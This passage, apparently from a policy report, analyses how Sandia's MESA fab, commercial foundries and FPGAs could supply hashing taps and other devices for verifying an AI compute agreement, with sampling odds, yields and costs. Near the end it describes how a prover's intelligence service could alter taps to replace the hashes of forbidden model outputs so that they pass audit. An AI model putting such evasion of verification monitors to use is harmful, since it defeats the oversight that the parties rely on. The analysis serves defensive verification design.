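Suppose MESA makes 1,000 identical taps for American data centres, and China relies on them as the verifier. A site with 200,000 GPUs needs about 800 taps, one per pod, so China can destroy up to 200. If the United States has altered *k* chips and China draws *n*, the chance that every altered chip escapes is

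(1000 − *n*)/1000 × (999 − *n*)/999 × …, with *k* factors.

For 10 altered chips and 200 draws, this is about 0.106, so China has an 89% chance of drawing at least one. The other combinations are:

| Chips drawn | 1 altered | 10 altered | 50 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Random draws are unlikely to find a single altered chip, but that chip could hide only one pod, or about 0.13% of the site's GPUs. Ten altered chips could hide 1.3%, or 2,560 GPUs, and fifty could hide 6.4%. With ten, the United States would have an 11% chance of escaping detection. Whether it would take that chance depends on what it could do with the hidden GPUs and how badly it wants to avoid being caught.

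The table assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If the alteration is in the masks, all 1,000 chips have it, including the first one drawn. Detection then depends entirely on whether the imaging can show the change, and drawing more chips won't help if it can't.

China should also sample taps already in use, because the United States could replace good chips with altered ones after the first inspection. Nuclear researchers similarly suggest that inspectors could take the warhead that supplies the template directly from a missile. If China removes 20 of the 800 taps each month and 10 are altered, its chance of finding at least one is about 22% a month and 95% over a year. The taps would have to be easy to replace, and each chip would have to erase its signing key before it leaves the building.

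The cost of the lost chips is probably less important than the work of examining them. Imaging takes expensive equipment and many hours, and 240 chips a year would be a serious burden for one laboratory. China could examine a few chips fully and check the rest more quickly for swapped dies, but it might then miss a subtle change.

### A third country as the maker

The two rivals could instead buy from a fab in a country that both consider neutral. Neither would have to admit the other to its own plants, and the maker would have less reason to favour one side. But under Cankaya's rule about home-made chips, neither side could trust chips from a neutral fab.

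Neutrality is also hard to guarantee. Both intelligence services would have strong reasons to infiltrate the same factory, and the country would probably depend on one side for trade, defence or chipmaking equipment. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) examines how the severity of a Trojan threat changes when adversaries in the supply chain collude. A government may be able to force such collusion by pressuring the designer, the foundry and the packaging company at once, in which case dividing the work among them gives little protection.

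A third country seems more useful as an additional checker. It could supply the third cluster in Cankaya's audit room or run one of the neutral authorities that Ilhan and colleagues propose. A mistake or a secret deal would then do less damage, because the two main parties would still have their own devices.

### What a classified site permits

MESA can easily take part in the first arrangement, since no foreigner has to enter and the other side needs to see only the chips' outputs. It is a very poor place for a run that both sides watch, because the same line makes parts for nuclear warheads and observers who stayed for weeks could learn about its processes, output and schedules. Since April 2025, a US defence law has also generally barred Chinese and Russian citizens from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the government grants a waiver.

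Random draws are a borderline case. Inspectors could choose chips from sealed trays outside the secure area, so they would not need to enter it. But a rival's laboratory would, by design, receive a sample of the chip and the layout to compare it with. For CMOS7, this would require an exemption from arms export rules and a decision that the hardened cells are no longer too sensitive to share.

| Arrangement | What the other side must see | Possible at MESA? |
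|---|---|---|
| Each side makes its own | The device's outputs | Yes |
| Both watch one run | The masks, the line, packaging and the layout | Very unlikely |
| Random draws | Finished chips and the layout | Yes physically, but secrecy and export rules may prevent it |
| A third country makes the chips | The third country's evidence | Does not involve MESA, except as a possible designer |

If both sides must trust the same chip, the United States would do better to make it at an unclassified foundry such as SkyWater, using an ordinary process and a published design. Observers might still need special permission, but they would not be near warhead parts.

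### Whether other countries have such fabs

To compare separately made devices, each party needs its own source of them. Most of the other large nuclear powers have a suitable source, though few have a close equivalent of MESA. The table lists publicly known capabilities as of about 2025.

| Country | Domestic source | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| China | SMIC, a partly state-owned foundry with processes from old nodes to the 7 nm class | More than enough for the digital logic |
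| Russia | Mikron, at 180 and 90 nm; a state research institute, NIISI, has a small line at about 350 nm | Enough for the slower devices |
| Britain | A gallium arsenide plant that the Ministry of Defence bought in 2024 | Useful for optical and radio parts, but not for ordinary digital chips |
| France | STMicroelectronics, at 28 nm; the Leti research centre | More than enough for the slower devices |
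| India | The government's Semi-Conductor Laboratory, at 180 nm | Enough for the slower devices |

India's laboratory and Russia's NIISI are the most similar to MESA, since both are state-run and use old processes. India's 180 nm line is well ahead of the 800 nm that Wahby and colleagues gave for the country's domestic technology. France is unusual in that the same public agency, the CEA, runs the chip laboratory Leti and develops the country's nuclear warheads.

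China would not need a special laboratory fab. SMIC's processes are far newer than CMOS7, so China could probably put more hashing capacity on each chip than MESA can. This need not give China an advantage, because the United States also has newer domestic fabs. But if Washington insisted on using MESA for secrecy, the taps made there could limit the link speed for both sides.

A country with its own fab still depends partly on foreign suppliers. All these countries have relied on imported equipment, materials or design software, and a determined government would have to check those too. Britain has the clearest gap in digital chip production. It could buy the chips from an ally, which would probably be acceptable for an agreement with China but would break a strict rule that every party make its own.

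## How many parts, at what cost, and from which source

One lot of 25 wafers from MESA could hold enough hashing chips for every pod at a site with 200,000 GPUs, with more than a thousand chips left over. Packaging and testing are more likely than wafers to limit how many chips MESA can deliver. For a batch of this size, designing the chip would probably cost more than all the manufacturing.

### What MESA has delivered

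Sandia has published several delivery totals for MESA. The September 2016 figures from Sanchez and Molley were more than 30,000 hardened ASICs and 150,000 compound-semiconductor parts. *Sandia National Laboratories Microsystems Capabilities* (McCormick, 2020) gave about 300,000 parts across 44 products: 13 CMOS7 chips, 16 radio-frequency chips, 8 small compound-semiconductor circuits and 7 products of other kinds.

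Neither total has a stated start date. If both start from the same year, MESA delivered about 120,000 parts between the two presentations, or 30,000 a year. But the totals may not cover the same products.

Sandia News reports that in fiscal year 2023, MESA made, packaged, tested and delivered more than 46,000 parts for weapons and for qualification tests. There were 24 deliveries of silicon ASICs, 17 of compound-semiconductor parts and 7 of a specialised sensor. One of these deliveries, the largest in MESA's history, contained over 25,000 transistors. The other 47 therefore contained about 21,000 parts, an average of roughly 450 each, so the silicon ASICs can't have numbered much more than 21,000. The year may have been busy, since MESA completed its deliveries for two weapon programmes.

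The available figure for wafers is Sanchez and Molley's 1,000 starts a year, which refers to Sandia's old 6-inch line. The rate fell in fiscal year 2018, when Sandia wound down silicon production to change the wafer size. Sandia has since halved its production cycle times, but this doesn't necessarily mean twice as many wafers. A fab's output is the number of wafers in progress divided by the time each one takes, and Sandia may now have fewer in progress. A thousand starts a year is still a reasonable working assumption for the 8-inch line.

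### From wafers to working chips

The number of whole dies on a round wafer is approximately

*N* = π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 200 mm wafer and a 25 mm² die, the formula gives 1,257 − 89, or about 1,170 dies.

Some of these dies will have defects. If defects land at random with an average density *D*, the fraction of dies of area *A* without any is exp(−*AD*). At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 25 mm² die (0.25 cm²) has a yield of exp(−0.125), or 88%, which leaves about 1,030 good dies per wafer. Sandia doesn't publish a defect density for CMOS7, so the table covers a range of values.

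| Die | Whole dies per 200 mm wafer | Good dies at 0.2 defects per cm² | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm² (a minimal licence-checking chip) | 7,630 | 7,570 | 7,480 | 7,330 |
| 25 mm² (a small custom chip) | 1,170 | 1,110 | 1,030 | 910 |
| 144 mm² (Eiger) | 181 | 136 | 88 | 43 |
| 400 mm² (the larger ViArray that Sandia dropped) | 56 | 25 | 8 | 1 |

Defect density hardly matters for a small chip, but it matters a great deal for Eiger, the ready-made platform that suits a pod's tap.

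At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 1,000 wafers would yield about a million 25 mm² chips or 88,000 Eigers. MESA delivered at most about 21,000 silicon ASICs in fiscal year 2023. The gap exists partly because many wafers go to research, prototypes and other products, Sandia stores some for later, and engineers destroy some finished chips in tests.

A fab that makes small chips can produce them faster than anyone can package and test them. One lot of 25 wafers holds more than 25,000 good 25 mm² chips, which is more than MESA's silicon ASIC deliveries for the whole year. If each chip needs five minutes on a tester, counting every temperature and repeat test, a single tester running 24 hours a day, five days a week would need 18 weeks to test the lot. Each chip also needs space on a special board for burn-in, and packaging adds more work.

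MESA probably has little spare capacity for this, since Sandia National Laboratories describes its fabs as "low volume". More testers and an outside packaging company could raise the limit on output without any change to the fab. Outside packaging would create a gap in custody, which the government could reduce by marking each die beforehand and checking a sample afterwards.

### How many devices an agreement needs

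An American fab would mostly supply devices for other countries' data centres, because the verifier is the party that has to trust a tap. If the United States and China each made their own taps, MESA's workload would depend on how many AI chips China operates, and China's on how many the United States operates.

The number of devices also depends on where they go. The table assumes servers of 8 GPUs, racks of 72 and pods of 256. Its last three columns are for a million accelerators (GPUs or similar AI chips), so readers can scale them to any current estimate of a country's stock. The wafer counts assume 0.5 defects per square centimetre and one chip per device. The last column divides the number of devices by MESA's total output of 46,000 parts in fiscal year 2023.

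| One device per | Devices for a 200,000-GPU site | Devices per million accelerators | Wafers of 25 mm² chips | Wafers of Eiger chips | Years of MESA's total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 970 | 11,300 | 22 |
| Server | 25,000 | 125,000 | 122 | 1,420 | 2.7 |
| Rack | 2,778 | 13,889 | 14 | 158 | 0.3 |
| Pod | 782 | 3,907 | 4 | 45 | 0.1 |

If each accelerator had one small chip, MESA could make the wafers in about a year, but would need 22 years to produce the finished parts at its 2023 rate. Even 22 years is an underestimate, because more than half of the 2023 parts were single transistors, which are much simpler to test than a hashing chip. Making one device per server would still strain MESA, but one per pod would be a modest order. If the foreign data centres under an agreement had three million accelerators, they would need about 11,700 pod taps.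 The Eiger chips for these taps would take 133 wafers, or 13% of a year's wafer starts.

Larger pods need fewer taps but give the verifier less information. Cankaya notes that Google's pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators. A million accelerators would then need only about 111 tap positions, though each would carry far more traffic. Developers could also complete a frontier training run inside one such pod, and none of the pod's internal traffic would reach the taps between pods. The verifier would have to rely on the pod's outside link and its connection to storage.

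Taps at the edge of a site need the fewest devices. Cankaya estimates 600 gigabits a second of traffic for a 200,000-GPU site, which would need two 400-gigabit devices. He budgets for 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers to allow for a hundred times as much traffic. MESA can't make the receivers for these links, even in these small numbers.

Links inside the data centre are a much bigger market, but they are too fast for MESA. Cankaya suggests putting passive splitters on the links between pods and using an optical switch to send traffic from one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, the FPGA would need to handle about 20 gigabits a second per pod. Hashing all the storage traffic would take another three to six FPGAs per pod. A 200,000-GPU site would therefore need 3,100 to 5,500 FPGAs for its internal links, compared with 150 at its edge.

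Verification requires far fewer comparison processors than taps. An audit room needs at least three processors, only one of which has to be American. Even with several spares per room, a hundred audit rooms would need only a few hundred American processors, fewer than the 782 taps for one large site.

### One large data centre

Suppose the United States supplies pod taps for a Chinese site with 200,000 GPUs. The site would need 782 taps for the pods and perhaps 78 spares. The agreement might also let one side remove 20 taps a month for destructive inspection, as in the earlier example. Over five years, inspection would use another 1,200 taps, more than the number in service, bringing the total to about 2,060.

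At 88 good Eigers per wafer, the hashing chips for all of them would fit on 24 wafers, just within one lot. If the defect density were twice as high, the chips would take 48 wafers. Testing at five minutes per chip would take about a week and a half. Supplying a single site is well within MESA's capacity, provided the order can wait behind weapons work.

A broken tap would be expensive for the operator, because all of a pod's outside traffic passes through it. At 385,000 tokens a second and Cankaya's price of $2 per million tokens, a pod earns about $67,000 a day. The operator should therefore keep spares on site, and it would be worth paying for a second tap that can take over immediately.

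### What MESA costs to run

There appears to be no public price for a CMOS7 wafer, a place on one of Sandia's shared wafers, a set of masks, or Sandia's packaging and testing. MESA's funding gives a rough idea of the cost per wafer. Holmes reported in 2015 that MESA received about $50 million a year in base funding from NNSA. GAO reported that NNSA decided in 2019 to invest about $1 billion over 20 years to upgrade and sustain MESA's chipmaking, or another $50 million a year on average.

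Dividing these sums by 1,000 wafers gives $50,000 to $100,000 per wafer. This estimate could be too high, because the money also pays for research and the compound-semiconductor fab. It could be too low, because weapons programmes pay for additional staff and materials, and prices have risen since 2015.

One more lot would cost NNSA much less than this average, because the fab has to pay for its staff and cleanrooms however many wafers it starts. When Sandia changed its wafer size, for example, it could pay 85% of the cost from the fab's regular operating budget because existing staff did much of the work. An outside customer's price would depend on how much of the fixed cost Sandia bills them for.

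A country without such a fab would also have to build one. The MESA construction project had cost $468 million by its completion in 2008, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Microsystems and Engineering Sciences Applications (MESA) Project*. NNSA spent another $150 million between fiscal years 2012 and 2019 to replace or refurbish equipment and infrastructure in the silicon fab. It also considered a new production facility, which would have cost several billion dollars, but decided against it. Building a fab just for a few thousand taps would make no sense, so a national fab is a realistic source only if it is already funded for weapons or other work.

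### A price for 2,000 taps

The cost of a batch is

total = design + masks + (wafers × cost per wafer) + chips × (packaging + testing)

Each tap in this example has two chips, an Eiger that does the hashing and a small custom chip that receives the gigabit signal. The batch needs 23 wafers of Eigers and 2 of receivers, plus 5 for prototypes.

A Sandia design project listed by McCormick gives some idea of the first term. It cost $9 million over three years and involved about 30 staff. Its goal was a hardened computer in which a trusted processor, made in Sandia's 180 nm process, works alongside faster chips made with commercial technology. This is similar to having a trusted comparison processor supervise AI chips, and more ambitious than a pod's tap, so $6 million to $12 million for the tap, including its new receiver, seems a cautious estimate.

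| Item | Calculation | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | Both chips | $6–12 million | Estimate, guided by Sandia's $9 million project |
| Masks | 24 for the receiver and 1 for Eiger, at $2,000–10,000 each | $0.05–0.25 million | Estimate |
| Wafers | 30 at $50,000–100,000 | $1.5–3 million | MESA's funding divided by 1,000 wafers |
| Packaging | 4,000 chips at $50–500 | $0.2–2 million | Estimate |
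| Testing and burn-in | 4,000 chips at $50–500, plus $0.1–0.5 million for boards and needle cards | $0.3–2.5 million | Estimate |
| Total | | $8–20 million | |
| Per tap | 2,000 taps | $4,000–10,000 | |

Even at the top of this range, the chips in a tap cost a tenth of the $100,000 that a 1% budget allows for each pod. That leaves ample money for the tap's circuit board, enclosure and installation. The whole batch would cost less than 0.1% of the $27.4 billion that the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests for nuclear weapons work.

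Design accounts for about 60 to 75% of the total cost. A second batch of 2,000 could reuse the design, masks and test equipment, so it would cost about $1,000 to $3,500 per tap. Doubling the defect density would add 24 wafers to either batch, or $600 to $1,200 per tap. So whether the design works the first time matters more than a mistake in the wafer price.

If every server needs a device, Eiger chips for 125,000 servers would take about 1,420 wafers, which would cost $71 million to $142 million at the same price per wafer. A smaller custom chip would reduce the wafer cost to between $6 million and $12 million, but packaging and testing would cost $12.5 million to $125 million. MESA would also need either years or a much larger test floor to finish the order.

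### What a commercial foundry would change

SkyWater is the obvious alternative among accredited suppliers. In June 2025, it bought a 200 mm fab in Texas that works at nodes from 130 to 65 nm. SkyWater says the fab adds about 400,000 wafer starts a year. But EE Times' *SkyWater Quadruples Capacity with Infineon Acquisition* (2025) quotes an executive who gives 400,000 as the company's new total, about four times the old one, which would mean the fab added about 300,000. Either way, the Texas fab alone can start at least 300 times as many wafers as MESA.

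At 90 nm, a tap's logic takes up so little space that the chip could be 4 mm², most of it for external connections. Seventeen wafers would then hold enough chips for 125,000 servers. Commercial packaging and testing companies routinely handle orders of this size.

Even if SkyWater's wafers were free, a batch of 2,000 taps would cost only 15 to 19% less than at MESA, because the programme would still have to pay for the design. A 90 nm mask set is also likely to cost several times as much as a 350 nm set. SkyWater doesn't appear to publish prices for shared runs on its hardened process, so a programme would have to ask for a quote.

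The Defense Department plans to invest up to $170 million in SkyWater, a little over a third of what it cost to build MESA. The investment includes cleanroom space at SkyWater's accredited foundry, where other customers share the running costs.

They also make the government a less important customer. An order of 30 wafers is less than a hundredth of one percent of 400,000, so SkyWater would have little commercial reason to prioritise it. IonQ's own needs may soon compete with the order, since All About Circuits reports that IonQ has linked the purchase to testing 200,000-qubit quantum systems by 2028. A verification programme should put delivery dates and custody rules in its contract and confirm that the accreditation covers the site that will make its wafers.

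SkyWater's existence might make it harder to use MESA, because Sanchez and Molley list not competing with industry as one of Sandia's main rules for outside work. A verification agency would probably have to explain why a commercial supplier isn't good enough. It would have a better case if it needed cleared staff and government custody at every step than if it only needed a cheap 90 nm hashing chip.

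Research fabs are a middle option. NY CREATES's *Infrastructure and Capabilities* describes a line in New York state that makes customers' 65 nm designs. The line can start more than 10,000 full-process wafers a year, ten times as many as MESA, and its 300 mm wafers are larger. But several organisations share the building, so it would need more security to match MESA's custody.

An ordinary foundry without accreditation would offer the lowest wafer prices and more capacity than an agreement could use. But the government would know less about who handled the chips, so it would have to spend some of the savings on examining samples.

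### What an FPGA would cost

FPGAs are the fastest option because the chips already exist. For a 400-gigabit link, Cankaya suggests a mid-range model that costs about $4,000 when bought in volume, and budgets $5,000 each to be safe. He estimates that the 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers for the edge of a site would cost $885,000 in total. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which makes the hardware about 0.01% of the data centre's cost.

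Internal taps cost far more. By Cankaya's figures, sampling the links between pods costs about $25,000 per pod, and hashing the storage traffic costs $35,000 to $90,000 per pod, depending on whether the operator has to replace its transceivers. For 782 pods, the total is $47 million to $90 million, which is still only 0.5 to 1% of the cost of a site like Colossus 1.

A pod's gigabit link needs only a small FPGA, which might cost tens or hundreds of dollars, so price is no reason to make pod taps at MESA. Designing and verifying the FPGA's logic could still take four to seven months if nobody has done that work in advance, but the team can skip layout, masks and wafers.

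| Source | Time to the first devices | Price | Volume | Trust, for an American verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESA | About ten months to two years; 10–16 weeks for a repeat order with stored wafers | $4,000–10,000 per tap for 2,000, and less for repeats | Thousands a year | Highest, with cleared staff and custody of every step |
| Accredited foundry (SkyWater) | Probably one to two years | Similar for 2,000; far lower per chip for 100,000 | Millions a year | High, if accreditation covers the site and every step |
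| Ordinary foundry | Probably one to two years | Lowest wafer price, plus the cost of inspecting samples | Millions a year | Lower, and dependent on where the plant is |
| Off-the-shelf FPGA | Weeks if the design is ready and the parts are in stock | Up to $5,000 for a 400 Gb/s link; much less for a pod's link | Thousands at short notice | Moderate; the buyer is hard to target, but the chip often comes from a foreign fab |

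### Whether anyone needs to make new chips

Cankaya argues that verification should not depend on newly fabricated chips, because his target of weeks or months requires supply chains that already exist and can grow quickly. One good precedent is Germany's stock exchange, which used 60 commercial devices to tap and record its network traffic in Frankfurt, where regulations require timestamped records. Cankaya estimates that the necessary commodity hardware costs less than $10,000 a unit.

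He also thinks sabotage is harder than it sounds. A prover that wants to cheat in secret has to make a tap send false hashes that will still pass a later audit, because the verifier would notice if a broken tap stopped sending hashes. It also has to succeed every time, since one failure could expose it. If each tap contains several simple devices from different supply chains, the prover must subvert all of them in the same way.

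Governments already accept a similar approach for their own secrets. Cankaya cites a German network card that handles classified NATO traffic. Its manufacturer loads the circuit into a finished FPGA at a secure site, which gives some of the same protection as Sandia's half-made wafers.

The best reply is that his checks protect the prover better than the verifier. The prover recomputes every hash, so it would quickly discover a tap that leaked its secrets. Nobody recomputes the hashes on the verifier's behalf. Suppose the prover's intelligence service alters the FPGAs before the verifier buys them, so that when a certain pattern appears in the traffic, the tap replaces the hash of a forbidden answer with the hash of an innocent one. The prover sees the false hash on its own copy of the signal and says nothing. Months later it hands over the innocent answer, which passes the audit because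 the model can produce it.

Cankaya's defence against this is to use devices from different supply chains, but commercial FPGAs may not be different enough. A few companies dominate the market, and some of their products come from the same foundry in Taiwan. Commercial FPGAs also break his own rule about home-made chips. A MESA chip would be a very different second device because it has a different maker, process and design flow, and the prover would need separate access to a guarded site to alter it. If the FPGA and the MESA chip hash the same pod's traffic and their results differ, the verifier learns that something is wrong.

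This reply doesn't answer his point about time. A government that signs an agreement next month can't wait a year for MESA, so it should install FPGAs first and add the MESA chips when they are ready. The taps need a replaceable module for this from the start. A government could also order the MESA chips before there is an agreement, which would be a small risk at $8 million to $20 million for a batch.

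The reply also applies only to slow devices. MESA cannot supply a second chip to check the first on a 400-gigabit link, so only Cankaya's approach is practical there. For a pod's link, a domestic commercial foundry could also supply the second chip. MESA's advantage in that case is tighter custody, which matters more for a few critical chips than for thousands of ordinary ones.

### Choosing a source for each device

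A government could choose a source by asking these questions in order:

1. Must both sides trust the same chip? If so, use an unclassified foundry and a published design, and let both sides examine samples.
2. Would the party that relies on the device discover a wrong output by other means? If so, buy the device off the shelf.
3. Is the device too fast for the national fab? If so, use commercial FPGAs from at least two supply chains and compare their outputs.
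4. Does the programme need more than about 10,000 a year? If so, use an accredited commercial foundry. An extra 10,000 chips would already be about half as many as MESA's largest possible total of silicon ASICs in 2023.
5. If every answer is no, use the national fab, with FPGAs as a stopgap.

The table applies these questions to an American government and a site with 200,000 GPUs.

| Device | Number for the site | Source |
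|---|---|---|
| Hashing tap on a pod's link | 782 | FPGAs first, then a MESA chip beside each one |
| Hashing tap at the site's edge | 2–150 | FPGAs from at least two supply chains |
| Hashing tap on internal links | 3,100–5,500 | FPGAs from at least two supply chains |
| Gateway | 782 | Off-the-shelf hardware, with a random-number generator from each party's own fab |
| Interlock on a capped rack link | 2,778 | MESA for a few sites; SkyWater for many |
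| Comparison processor | At least three, one of them American | MESA for the American one |
| Guarantee processor | Up to 200,000 | Unclassified foundry with a published design |
| Tamper sensor for an American tap | 782 | MESA |
| Tamper sensor that can disable AI chips | Up to 200,000 | Unclassified foundry with a published design |
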